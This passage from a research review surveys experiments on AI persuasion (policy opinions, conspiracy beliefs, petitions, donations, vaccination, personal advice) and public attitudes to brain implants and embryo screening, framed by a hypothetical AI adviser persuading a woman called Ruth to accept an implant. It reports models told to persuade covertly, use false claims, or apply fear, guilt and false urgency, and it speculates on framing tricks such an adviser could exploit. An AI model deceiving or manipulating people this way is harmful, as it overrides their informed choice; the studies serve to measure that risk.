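| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters was measured within a single experiment. By the same measure, its lead before coaching was 6.0 points, so coaching narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more checkable claims, but the opinion change they produced rose by only about one point, which could easily be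 chance.

No individual human clearly beat the AI either. Of 318 estimates for individual persuaders, three exceeded the AI's by enough to pass a conventional statistical test, but about 16 would have passed by chance even if every human had equalled the AI.

Slowing the AI down did remove its lead. Normally it replied in under a second with almost 300 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to type 54. When the researchers made the AI wait about as long and write about as little, it lost 4.2 points and did no better than the coached debaters. This counts against the idea that current systems already have strange and powerful methods of persuasion, like the methods Go programs discovered for playing Go. Ruth's adviser would still have the advantage of speed, since nobody will slow it down. But people speak much faster than they type, so humans might close some of the gap in a spoken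 conversation.

### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think speed helps because it lets the AI fit more checkable claims into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the slowed one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect on opinions. Participants also rated the slowed AI much lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

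Thirteen averages are not many, and something else that increases with the number of claims could be responsible. Even if the claims do matter, it isn't clear why. Each one might add a little persuasion. A long list might also be more likely to include the one fact that a particular listener cares about, in which case an adviser that has known Ruth for six years might be able to persuade her with a few sentences. Or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing what is on it. Ruth could guard against that by asking for only the three best reasons.

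False claims persuaded about as well as true ones. Participants were also very bad at noticing them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how much participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Lying doesn't seem to give an advantage, at least on policy questions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) told one large model to use invented information and found that this didn't make it more persuasive. This was a weak test, however, because the share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

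### What makes one AI more persuasive than another

That 2025 study is also the largest attempt to find out what raises an AI's persuasive power. It covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The main gains were these:

| Change to the AI | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o in place of an earlier one | 3.5 |
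| Choosing the best of 12 or more draft replies, in freely downloadable models | 2.3 |
| Choosing the best of 12 or more draft replies, in commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to argue with facts, compared with just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

Larger models are only modestly more persuasive. If the trend continued, a million times as much computing would add fewer than ten points. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably equal in size, so the 3.5-point difference between them came from the later stages of training, where companies keep changing their methods. A forecast based on size alone is therefore unreliable and may well be too low.

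Choosing among draft replies is a small, real version of the search described in the theoretical arguments. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, predicted which draft would persuade the listener most. Choosing drafts this way made a small free model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, but it did little for commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models produce drafts too similar for the choice to matter much. Ruth's adviser might write more varied drafts and predict her reactions better, but so far search has not come close to producing a breakthrough in persuasion.

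The tiny gain from personal information is less reassuring than it looks, because the AI had so little of it. In some versions the AI knew only the participant's starting opinion and the reason for it, and in others it also had nine facts such as age and political party. After six years of conversations with Ruth about tax, health and a family quarrel, an adviser would know far more, so the experiment provides little evidence about what it could do with that knowledge.

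The researchers also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were false.

Telling a model to supply more information doesn't reliably make it more persuasive, and newer models don't all respond to instructions in the same way. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people. In their first experiment, a conversation with an AI raised the share of people who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video by a human advocate. The comparison favours the AI, because the video lasted at most a minute and the typical conversation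 had seven turns. The instruction to use facts, copied word for word from the 2025 study, clearly reduced GPT-4.1's effect, from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7.

### Beliefs that people hold firmly

Conspiracy theories are a better comparison with Ruth's refusal than policy opinions are, because many policy opinions are mild, while psychologists had long doubted that a short exchange of evidence could do much to change the minds of conspiracy believers. In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked believers to describe a theory they found convincing and say why, then had GPT-4 Turbo answer their reasons one by one. Belief fell substantially, and the effect was about as large two months later.

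In *Just the Facts*, the same researchers (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tried to find out what causes this by removing one feature of the conversation at a time. Participants began with an average belief of about 82 out of 100, and an ordinary conversation with GPT-4 lowered it by 10.9 points. The fall was about as large when the researchers warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, when they called the exchange a debate, and when they told the AI to inform people without trying to persuade them. It was clearly smaller, at 3.8 points, only when the AI had to use stories and appeals to feeling instead of evidence and reasoning.

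A second experiment used the newer GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 among people who chatted about an unrelated topic. Most believers still kept their belief. Of those who started above the midpoint of the scale, 16.5% ended below it in the first experiment and 23% in the second.

Two results are relevant to Ruth, who regards her refusal as important and has announced it to her friends. When people called a theory very important to their view of the world, the AI lowered their belief in it by 9.8 points more than the irrelevant chat did. For less important theories the figure was 14.7 points, although the difference between the two groups may be due to chance. Among people whose friends and family mostly shared the belief, the effect was 7.3 points. Personal importance and social support may therefore weaken persuasion, but they didn't prevent it.

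People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs somewhat more, but even those with little trust in it shifted by about 11 points. Costello and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment in which people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much. Deference to AI as such can therefore explain only a small part of these results. The results don't show how much deference could add for someone like Ruth, who has good reasons to trust one particular adviser.

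The conspiracy experiments don't fit well with the explanation based on the number of claims. Telling the AI to be brief halved its words and cut its claims from about 26 to 18 per conversation, yet belief fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than usual. The experiment was too small to detect modest differences, but its margin of error rules out a drop in persuasive effect as large as the 4.2 points seen with the slowed AI on policy questions. Perhaps cutting claims by a third is too little to matter, or perhaps the long waits between messages also made the slowed AI less persuasive. Costello and colleagues suspect that the right evidence matters more than the amount. If someone believes a theory because of one puzzling photograph, a good explanation of the photograph may weaken that belief more than thirty other facts would.

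An AI can also have some effect when few facts are known. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with an AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories about these events by about 7 points compared with an irrelevant chat, and worked clearly better than a printed list of the known facts. After the attack on Trump, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more often stressed how little anyone knew yet. The effect did not always extend to later events. People who had discussed the first attempt on Trump were less inclined to expect a cover-up of a second attempt two months later, but those who had discussed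 Kirk's death were no less suspicious about a later mass shooting.

All of these conversations moved people towards the truth, but AI can also lead people away from it, on average about as effectively. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for it or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. Some newer models raised belief more, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 23 points, Grok 4 at 21 and Gemini 3 Pro at 16, but GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory even when instructed to argue for it.

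However, very large changes toward the truth were more common. With the unguarded GPT-4o, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against their theory, but only 7% did when the AI argued in favor. When the AI later corrected its false claims, people ended up believing the theory slightly less than they had at the start.

These experiments also gave different results on lying. When the ordinary GPT-4o was told to use only accurate arguments, its effect in favour of conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. In the conversations where it did argue in favour, it kept 64% of its usual effect. False claims evidently help to persuade people of a false conclusion, but carefully chosen true claims can achieve much of the same effect.

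People differed in how easily they were persuaded. The researchers estimated the gap in belief between someone who heard the case for a theory and a similar person who heard the case against it. The gap was 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39 in the most persuadable. People who trusted AI were persuaded more, while frequent users of AI were persuaded less. Ruth trusts AI and uses it often, so it is hard to say how easily she would be persuaded. Everyone in the study began unsure, so we can't infer from the results how well an AI would persuade people who had firmly rejected a theory.

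### Speech and length

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 616 people in Britain, most of whom spoke aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes. The researchers gave the AI a position to hold in some conversations but never told it to persuade anyone. When it held that feminism had not gone far enough, opinions moved towards that view by the equivalent of about 10 points on a 100-point scale. When it held that feminism had gone too far, they moved about 4 points the other way. Even with no assigned position, the AI shifted opinions about 4 points towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough.

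The researchers also looked for sycophancy, here meaning that the AI praised people or avoided seriously challenging them. It made people enjoy the conversation more and rate the AI as more persuasive, but it wasn't associated with how much their opinions changed. This is only weak evidence that flattery doesn't persuade, because at least 87% of the conversations in every group were sycophantic, leaving few others for comparison.

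*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) also reports persuasion in speech, though its spoken group had only 24 people. AI can therefore persuade people through speech. But Frantzi and colleagues didn't compare the AI with a human speaker, so their results can't show whether AI's advantage over skilled humans in text extends to speech.

Conversations persuade people more than single messages do, but a single message achieves most of the effect. In the 2025 policy experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the figure was 52%. The messages therefore achieved about 71% and 66% of the effect of a conversation. In the conspiracy experiments, a single message written for the particular believer achieved about 79%. Another hour on the same subject might add little. This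 doesn't apply to Ruth's 730 hours with her adviser, because most of them were spent on other subjects and built up her trust.

### Donations, and opinions months later

In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants talked by text with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI concentrated on what a donation would achieve, because Hackenburg and colleagues had found in their petition experiments that the arguments that best change opinions don't necessarily get people to act.

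Compared with an irrelevant chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts, but the share of people who gave anything was also 6 percentage points higher than with the canvassers. The canvassers had to type, which is presumably not how they usually raise money. Participants had also only just received the £1 bonus and would hardly miss it.

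The researchers contacted everybody again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 people who answered the policy questions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the same follow-up, the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and those who had talked to the AI donated no more of it than the others did.

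In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The later study still found about 15% after several months, whereas a steady loss of 60% a month would leave almost nothing by the tenth. The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the change disappears quickly and a small part lasts. Changes in conspiracy beliefs faded little over two months, possibly because a good answer to a factual question stays good, while people keep hearing new arguments about policy. Ruth's decision partly resembles each case, because it depends on facts about the device and on how she wants to live.

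### From a policy opinion to an operation

The people in these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for pay, and most stayed for the whole conversation. They may be easier to persuade than other people. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* offers weak evidence for this. Its one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income moved registered voters by 0.36 standard deviations. In a separate test on the same subject, two models moved people from an online panel that many of these experiments use by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. The two tests differed in other ways too, so the difference in participants may explain only part of the gap.

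The stakes were also low. Someone who raises their rating of a policy from 40 to 60 can lower it again tomorrow. Ruth would have good reason to check the adviser's claims, ask for time and talk to other people, whereas participants had little reason to do any of this and only about 15 minutes.

The result that seems most relevant to her is still that the AI persuaded 48% of initial opponents. If a survey finds that most people reject brain implants, we can't assume that they would still reject them after fifteen minutes with a skilled AI. Opposition to something people have barely considered may be quite shallow, which would make it more plausible that an AI could win wide acceptance.

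It is much weaker evidence about a firm refusal. The studies counted anyone on the opposing side of a scale's midpoint as an opponent, and many of them may have been only slightly against the proposal. Even the 2025 study's estimate for its most persuasive AI, 26.5 points, would move someone from 10 to 36.5, well short of support. Individual changes vary around that average, so some people who start at 10 would cross the midpoint, but neither study reports how many. The conspiracy believers, who began around 81, are probably a closer match for Ruth, and at least three quarters of those who started above the midpoint ended at or above it.

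## Experiments on actions, health and personal decisions

Giving up a conspiracy theory requires no further action, but Ruth would have to find a surgeon, sign a consent form and turn up for the operation. Researchers have tested whether AI can get people to act as well as agree, though mostly with acts far smaller than hers. They found that changing what people do is partly a separate problem from changing what they think, and that the effect of AI persuasion varies enormously from one act to another.

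### Petitions, small gifts and clicks

The two petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in September 2025 and March 2026, involved 14,779 British adults. Most of them talked for about seven minutes with a commercial AI model instructed to get them to sign a real petition without revealing that aim. The petitions covered subjects such as pig farming, facial recognition and nuclear disarmament. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they opened a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the campaign and clicked to sign.

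The AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, less than the 19.7 already mentioned for the second, which tested techniques designed to produce action. It had less success with other actions. In the first experiment, people could give some of a bonus of between 50p and £4 to the organisation behind the petition, and the AI raised the average gift by 8p. They could also raise money for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at 3p a click. The AI increased the average by 2.3 clicks, and when the petition on child poverty was excluded, even that effect might have been due to chance. Clicks and signatures can't be compared directly, but the AI seems to have been much better at persuading people to sign than to do a few minutes of tedious work.

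The correlation between the AI's effects on opinions and its effects on signatures was 0.05 across 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. These figures compare versions of the AI, so they don't mean that a person's opinion has no bearing on what that person does. With so few versions, a fairly strong correlation could also have gone undetected.

The results for factual argument are better evidence of a gap between attitude and action. Arguing from facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change opinions, but it increased signing by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight techniques in the second experiment. Helping people plan when and how they would sign produced an increase of 21.2 points, and leading them from shared values through small promises to a definite pledge produced 20.6. An AI free to mix all the techniques did best, at 23.7.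 Facts may therefore matter less when Ruth has to book something than when she is forming an opinion. An operation also has many preliminary steps, such as a first consultation and a scan, which would suit a persuader who works through small commitments.

### Money and food supplements

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies using Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one each on health, finance and public policy in Britain, the United States and India. In the three health studies, people read about two invented supplements for a complaint such as poor sleep, one of which was stronger but had more side effects. The AI then gave them advice, with the hidden aim of moving them towards one of the two. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt and a false sense of urgency. In another, they gave it the same aim but told it not to deceive anyone.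 A control group read cards with equally one-sided reviews.

Afterwards, people could say whether they wanted to consult a health adviser about their chosen supplement, and could give up some or all of their bonus for a few days' supply. The finance and policy studies had similar pairs of tasks. These were the results for the AI compared with the cards:

| Subject | Opinions | Commitment without money | Commitment with money |
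|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | AI changed more | More people willing to sign a petition | No clear difference in donations |
| Finance | AI changed more | No clear difference in requests to see an adviser | More people staked their bonus |
| Health | Mixed | No clear difference in requests to see an adviser | No clear difference in buying a trial supply |

In the health studies, the manipulative AI reversed more people's preferences than either the cards or the AI without manipulative instructions. That second AI was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had.

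People may be more guarded about their bodies than about their savings, but the health results could have other explanations. The cards were unusually persuasive on health, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. People also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, which Akbulut and colleagues think may be due to its safety training. And the AI argued for one supplement over the other, never for taking a supplement at all, so the health studies hardly test whether it could persuade a reluctant person to take one.

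The researchers also checked how often the AI behaved manipulatively, though only in the policy conversations. It used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when they had told it to, and in 8.8% when they had not, yet it was about equally persuasive in both cases on every policy measure. People were less likely to change their minds when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged some other group. These are only correlations, and the AI may have appealed to guilt because the person was already resisting. Still, frequent manipulation was not a reliable sign of effective persuasion.

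Indian participants were more likely than British and American participants to make commitments on health and policy, even though fewer of them had strengthened their views.

### Bowel-cancer screening

A medical test is a bigger request than a supplement. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, studied 915 Americans aged 45 to 75 who had never had bowel-cancer screening. Some read a leaflet by medical experts, some read a single message that GPT-4.1 had written for someone of their age and sex, and others talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot. A control group read a short story. Everyone rated how likely they were to have each of two tests within a year. These were a test that needs only a stool sample and a colonoscopy, a much more unpleasant test in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel.

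The average rating for each test began at a little over 30 out of 100. For the stool test, the two kinds of AI message raised it by about 13 points more than the short story did, while the human experts' leaflet raised it by 7.5 points more. For the colonoscopy, which is more invasive, the AI messages still did better than the story but not better than the leaflet.

The AI still had an effect on the harder decision. Among people who started at 50 or below, either kind of AI message multiplied the odds of ending above 50 by about 4.4 for the colonoscopy and about 5.3 for the stool test. The researchers didn't find out whether anyone went on to have a test.

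### Vaccination

Vaccination is the closest tested case to accepting a change to one's body. It is slightly invasive and irreversible, and researchers can count the people who get it.

Here too, a change in intention is not necessarily a change in action. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose children had not, as far as the parents knew, been vaccinated against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer. On average, the parents put their chance of having the child vaccinated within a year at 27 out of 100. Talking to GPT-4o for at least three minutes raised this by 12 points when it wrote in its usual style and by 8 when it kept its messages short and chatty. Government leaflets raised it by 13. After 45 days,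 the leaflets still had an effect of about 6 points, while the chatbots' effects had shrunk to between 3 and 4, too small to distinguish from zero.

Neither the leaflets nor the chatbots clearly increased the number of children vaccinated. But only 82 children had been vaccinated by then, so the trial could have missed even a doubling of the vaccination rate. Parents assigned to a chatbot were also more likely to drop out. Of these 648 parents, 72 opened the survey but never reached the question about their intentions, compared with 9 of the 325 assigned to a leaflet. Some may have had technical trouble, but others probably didn't want to continue.

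Three trials in mainland China and Hong Kong did increase vaccination. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested two weeks' access to a chatbot built on GPT-4 among parents of teenage girls. The Hong Kong trials used simpler chatbots with prepared scripts and answers. *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested one that promoted a free vaccine against a common cause of pneumonia. *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* (Wong, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested one that promoted both vaccines to South Asian residents. The last column gives the persuasion rate, which adjusts for people who would have acted anyway.

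| Vaccine | People in the trial | Acted, with the chatbot | Acted, comparison group | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPV (vaccinated or booked) | 2,671 | 7.1% | 1.8% | about 5% |
| Pneumococcal | 374 | 29.4% | 18.7% | about 13% |
| Influenza | 610 | 68.0% | 2.0% | about 67% |
| COVID-19 | the same 610 | 2.3% | 0.7% | about 2%, possibly zero |

Almost three quarters of the Chinese parents were willing to vaccinate their daughters before the trial began, and the chatbot had no clear effect on that share. It seems to have worked mainly by getting willing parents to start acting, perhaps helped by the links that the organisers sent every four days. In the chatbot group, 49.1% consulted a health professional, but only 7.1% booked or obtained a vaccination, and 1.3% had their daughters vaccinated within the two weeks. Parents had to pay, and the most popular version of the vaccine had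 a waiting list of six months or more.

The influenza result is the largest effect on a bodily act in any of these trials. As in the invented Town A, almost everyone would otherwise have done nothing, but here the chatbot persuaded most of them to act. However, the formula doesn't distinguish people who oppose something from people who have never got round to it, and these participants were probably closer to the second group. Their average intention to be vaccinated was moderate at the start. The chatbot also helped them find a vaccination centre, explained how to book and sent reminders, and trained assistants answered questions that it couldn't. The exact size of the effect is also uncertain, because Wong and colleagues assigned whole groups of participants, rather than individuals, to the chatbot.

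The COVID-19 result shows that a high persuasion rate may be weak evidence of the persuader's ability. The same chatbot, used by the same people, had a persuasion rate of 67% for the influenza vaccine and 2% for the COVID-19 vaccine, although the two injections feel much the same. Participants' average intention to have the COVID-19 vaccine was slightly higher at the start than their intention to have the influenza vaccine. It was still fairly high three months after the programme ended, but only 7 of the 306 people with access to the chatbot had been vaccinated against COVID-19. More than three quarters of participants had caught COVID-19 in the previous year, so they may have seen little point in another dose.

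The pneumococcal trial gives the best indication of how many people remain unpersuaded. The chatbot offered four monthly sessions, tailored to how ready each person was to get vaccinated. A year after the last session, 45% of those offered the chatbot still had no intention of getting a free vaccine that health authorities recommend, compared with 51% of those who received standard videos. The average person completed fewer than two of the four sessions, so many had little exposure to the chatbot.

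### Following personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute trial that let people bring their own problems, whereas in the vaccination trials somebody else had decided what people should do. The institute's trial recruited 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem reported following the AI's advice.

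That figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because 59.5% of the hobby group also reported following advice from their chat. It also depends on what people remembered and were willing to admit, and the AI may have advised some of them to do things they already had in mind. Someone who already meant to see a doctor about a sore knee, and went after the AI told them to, would count as having followed its advice.

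The results on stakes matter more for Ruth, who has good reason to check advice about surgery more carefully than advice about tax. The researchers had an AI grade each conversation's advice on how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was. People reported following more than 60% of the high-stakes advice, and the researchers found no clear difference between high and low stakes. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice.

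But "high" here means high for everyday advice, and very few conversations seem to have reached the top of the scale. The researchers also used a filter to remove harmful suggestions, so following the advice was usually reasonable. The trial shows that people often act on sensible advice about things that matter to them, but it can't show whether they would have noticed bad advice.

Giving the AI access to personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The AI had only some questionnaire answers and basic facts about each person, far less than Ruth's adviser has. Flattery may also help, since people whom the AI flattered more were more likely to follow its advice, although sycophancy as a whole had no clear relation to following it. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites experiments in which sycophantic advice made people less inclined to act for other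 people's benefit, which could matter for Ruth's quarrel with her sister.

The advice didn't leave people better off. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, and by the follow-up there was no difference. People who had followed the advice were more likely than those who hadn't to say it had made them feel better, and their well-being had improved more. But both patterns were about as strong in the hobby group, so they may reflect the kind of person who acts on suggestions. Later endorsement can therefore be misleading. If the researchers had asked only satisfied users, they would have concluded that personal advice from an AI is good for people.

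Other evidence suggests that people don't always defer so readily. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 400 people chose how to invest a pension, received a recommendation and could then choose again. Those whose first choice was further from the recommendation kept about 92% of the extra distance in their final choice. Perhaps people follow advice more readily when they have asked for help with a problem than when they have already made a choice. Ruth, who decided against the implant long ago, would be in the second position.

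### From an injection to an implant

The most invasive act that researchers recorded in these experiments was getting an injection. They measured whether people intended to have a colonoscopy, but not whether they had one. None of the acts was meant to change what a person wants.

Extrapolating in a straight line from petitions through vaccines to brain implants would be guesswork. The AI lost its advantage over a leaflet when the medical test became more invasive. But results for the two Hong Kong injections were completely different even though the injections were equally invasive, and people followed personal advice about as often when the stakes were higher. Much of the variation must come from something other than the size of the act, plausibly cost, convenience or whether people already see a point in it.

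In all the vaccination trials, the persuader also agreed with the health authorities. A parent who wondered whether the chatbot was right could ask a doctor and would usually hear the same thing. Ruth's doctor might well advise against an implant she doesn't need, which would make her harder to persuade than the parents were, unless the doctor relied on the same AI.

AI seems to be good at getting people to do what they were already half willing to do. If implants became safe and ordinary, an AI that found the clinic, filled in the forms and sent reminders might greatly increase the number of people who got one, even if it changed few minds. This gives some support to the wide-acceptance claim, but only for a population that has already lost most of its objections. It hardly supports the irresistibility claim, because none of the trials deliberately recruited people who had firmly and repeatedly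 refused.

The long process leading up to an operation could make Ruth either less or more likely to have it. Many of the Chinese parents talked to a health professional but did not go on to the vaccination, and surgery would give Ruth more points at which to stop. It would also give her adviser more chances to persuade her. Ruth talks to her adviser every day, whereas the longest programme in these trials offered four sessions over three months.

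## Surveys and choice experiments on willingness to be changed

The adviser's task would be harder if more people started out opposed, as Ruth does, and if they held that view more firmly. Pollsters have asked Americans about brain implants and gene editing since at least 2016. Psychologists and philosophers have also run experiments in which they describe an offer in different ways and count how many people still refuse it.

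### Brain implants

Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* provides a baseline from a 2021 survey of American adults. Pew asked about a computer chip in the brain that would let people process information more quickly and accurately. 20% said they would want the chip and 78% said they would not. Only 13% thought its widespread use would be good for society, while 56% thought it would be bad and 31% weren't sure.

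By the persuasion-rate formula, raising the share of people who want the chip from 20% to 50% would require persuading 37.5% of those who don't already want it. Raising it to 95%, which is closer to what the irresistibility claim requires, would mean persuading 94% of them. The lower target doesn't seem far-fetched, at least in survey answers, since AI won over almost half of the opponents in the British policy experiments.

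In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who said they would refuse a similar chip rose from about two-thirds in 2016 to 78% in 2021, though Pew had changed the wording of the question. In 2016, according to the news site Rappler, 69% were worried about such implants and 68% about editing babies' genes to prevent disease.

Religion divided people more than age did. Among highly religious Americans, 81% said widespread use of the chip would be "meddling with nature" and cross a line, compared with half of the least religious. Scientific American's *Americans are wary about body enhancement technologies* reported a figure of 65% for highly religious people in 2016. More men (20%) than women (6%) expected the chip to be good for society. The youngest and oldest adults were about equally likely to want one after Pew controlled for religion, education and gender.

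The purpose of the implant made a bigger difference than any of these. Support was 77% for implants that help paralysed people to move and 64% for implants that treat mental decline in old age, but only 25% for implants that let people search the internet by thought. These answers show what people favour in general, and it is easier to favour an implant than to accept one. Still, mental decline affects many people who live long enough, so the line between treatment and enhancement may be easy to move. Ruth's adviser, for example, could start describing her need for approval as a mild disorder.

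A German study suggests that moral judgement partly explains why people accept some changes more readily than others. In *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation*, Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues (2026) had 1,142 people read about a brain-computer interface, a device that links brain activity to a machine. The descriptions varied the type of ability the device affected and its purpose. An earlier study by the same team found that people were less willing to use devices that affected thinking than devices for movement or the senses, and most willing to use devices that restored an impaired ability. In the new study, people's moral judgement of the device statistically accounted for the whole effect of both features on their willingness to use it. However, the researchers didn't experimentally vary these judgements, so someone who simply disliked a device may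 have rated it lower on every question.

People might also be less willing to accept a change if an AI recommends it. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults, in which 60% were uncomfortable with the use of AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment and 30% were comfortable. That discomfort may have little effect on what people do, since most people in the British trial of personal advice said they had done what the AI suggested. It would have even less effect on Ruth, who already discusses her test results with her adviser.

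### Gene editing and the choice of embryos

Surveys about genes mostly ask what people would choose for a child rather than for themselves, so the results apply only loosely to Ruth. But some of the researchers tested how much people's answers change, which Pew did not.

Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) asked 6,823 Americans about three ways of raising a child's chance of attending a top college from 3% to 5%. Each person considered one method and had to assume it was free. Those asked about a genetic method also had to assume that it was safe and that they were already having IVF (fertilisation outside the body).

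| Method | No moral objection | Average stated chance of using it | More than 50% likely to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the embryo's genes | 41% | 34% | 28% |
| Choosing an embryo by its genetic score | 58% | 43% | 38% |
| A course to prepare for the entrance test | 76% | 69% | 68% |

These figures are high for a gain of two percentage points. On average, people under 35 put their chance of using gene editing at 41%, higher than the full sample's average, though their moral views were about the same.

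The researchers also told some people that nine in ten comparable parents used the method, and others that one in ten did. The higher number raised people's stated chance of using it by 4 or 5 points, for both the preparation course and gene editing. An adviser could therefore probably make Ruth slightly more willing to get an implant by telling her that everyone was getting one.

People's approval can be as weakly held as their refusal. Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024), in *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, found that 72% of about 1,400 Americans approved of screening embryos for their genetic chances of various diseases and traits. In a separate experiment with 192 people, half rated 13 possible concerns, such as false expectations about the child, before giving their opinion, and half rated them afterwards. Approval was 43% in the first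 group and 71% in the second. Nearly all of the difference was because more people in the first group were uncertain, and disapproval was only about 4 points higher. The review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* also cautions that high approval in such surveys may reflect first impressions. If so, a plain list of drawbacks might do a lot to counter an AI's case for a new technology.

The University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits* summarises the newest evidence, a study led by Edmond Awad and published in August 2026. The researchers asked 735 Americans whether they would test embryos for four attributes. They gave another 732 people the genetic information for pairs of embryos and asked them to pick one from each pair.

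| Attribute | Would test for it | Drop in the chance of being picked when the risk was above average |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

People were more hesitant to ask for information on antisocial behaviour than on heart disease, but used it almost as much once they had it. A study of 623 adults in China found the same pattern, with slightly larger gaps. An adviser could exploit this by showing Ruth two implant models side by side and asking which she prefers, without ever asking whether she wants an implant. The comparison is limited, though, because Ruth can turn down both implants, while someone who must pick an embryo will use whatever information is available.

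Wording probably matters here too. Averaged across low IQ and antisocial behaviour, 61% were open to testing, more than the researchers expected from earlier studies. They suggest much of the difference arises because they asked about avoiding low IQ, while earlier studies asked about selecting for high IQ.

Differences between countries are harder to assess, because most of these surveys are American. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2016 survey covering 185 countries in which 18% agreed with gene editing for intelligence, and a 2017 survey of 11 countries that found little variation in people's intentions. Together with the similar results from China, these findings hint that nationality matters less than how the offer is described, but the evidence is limited.

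### Traits that people see as central

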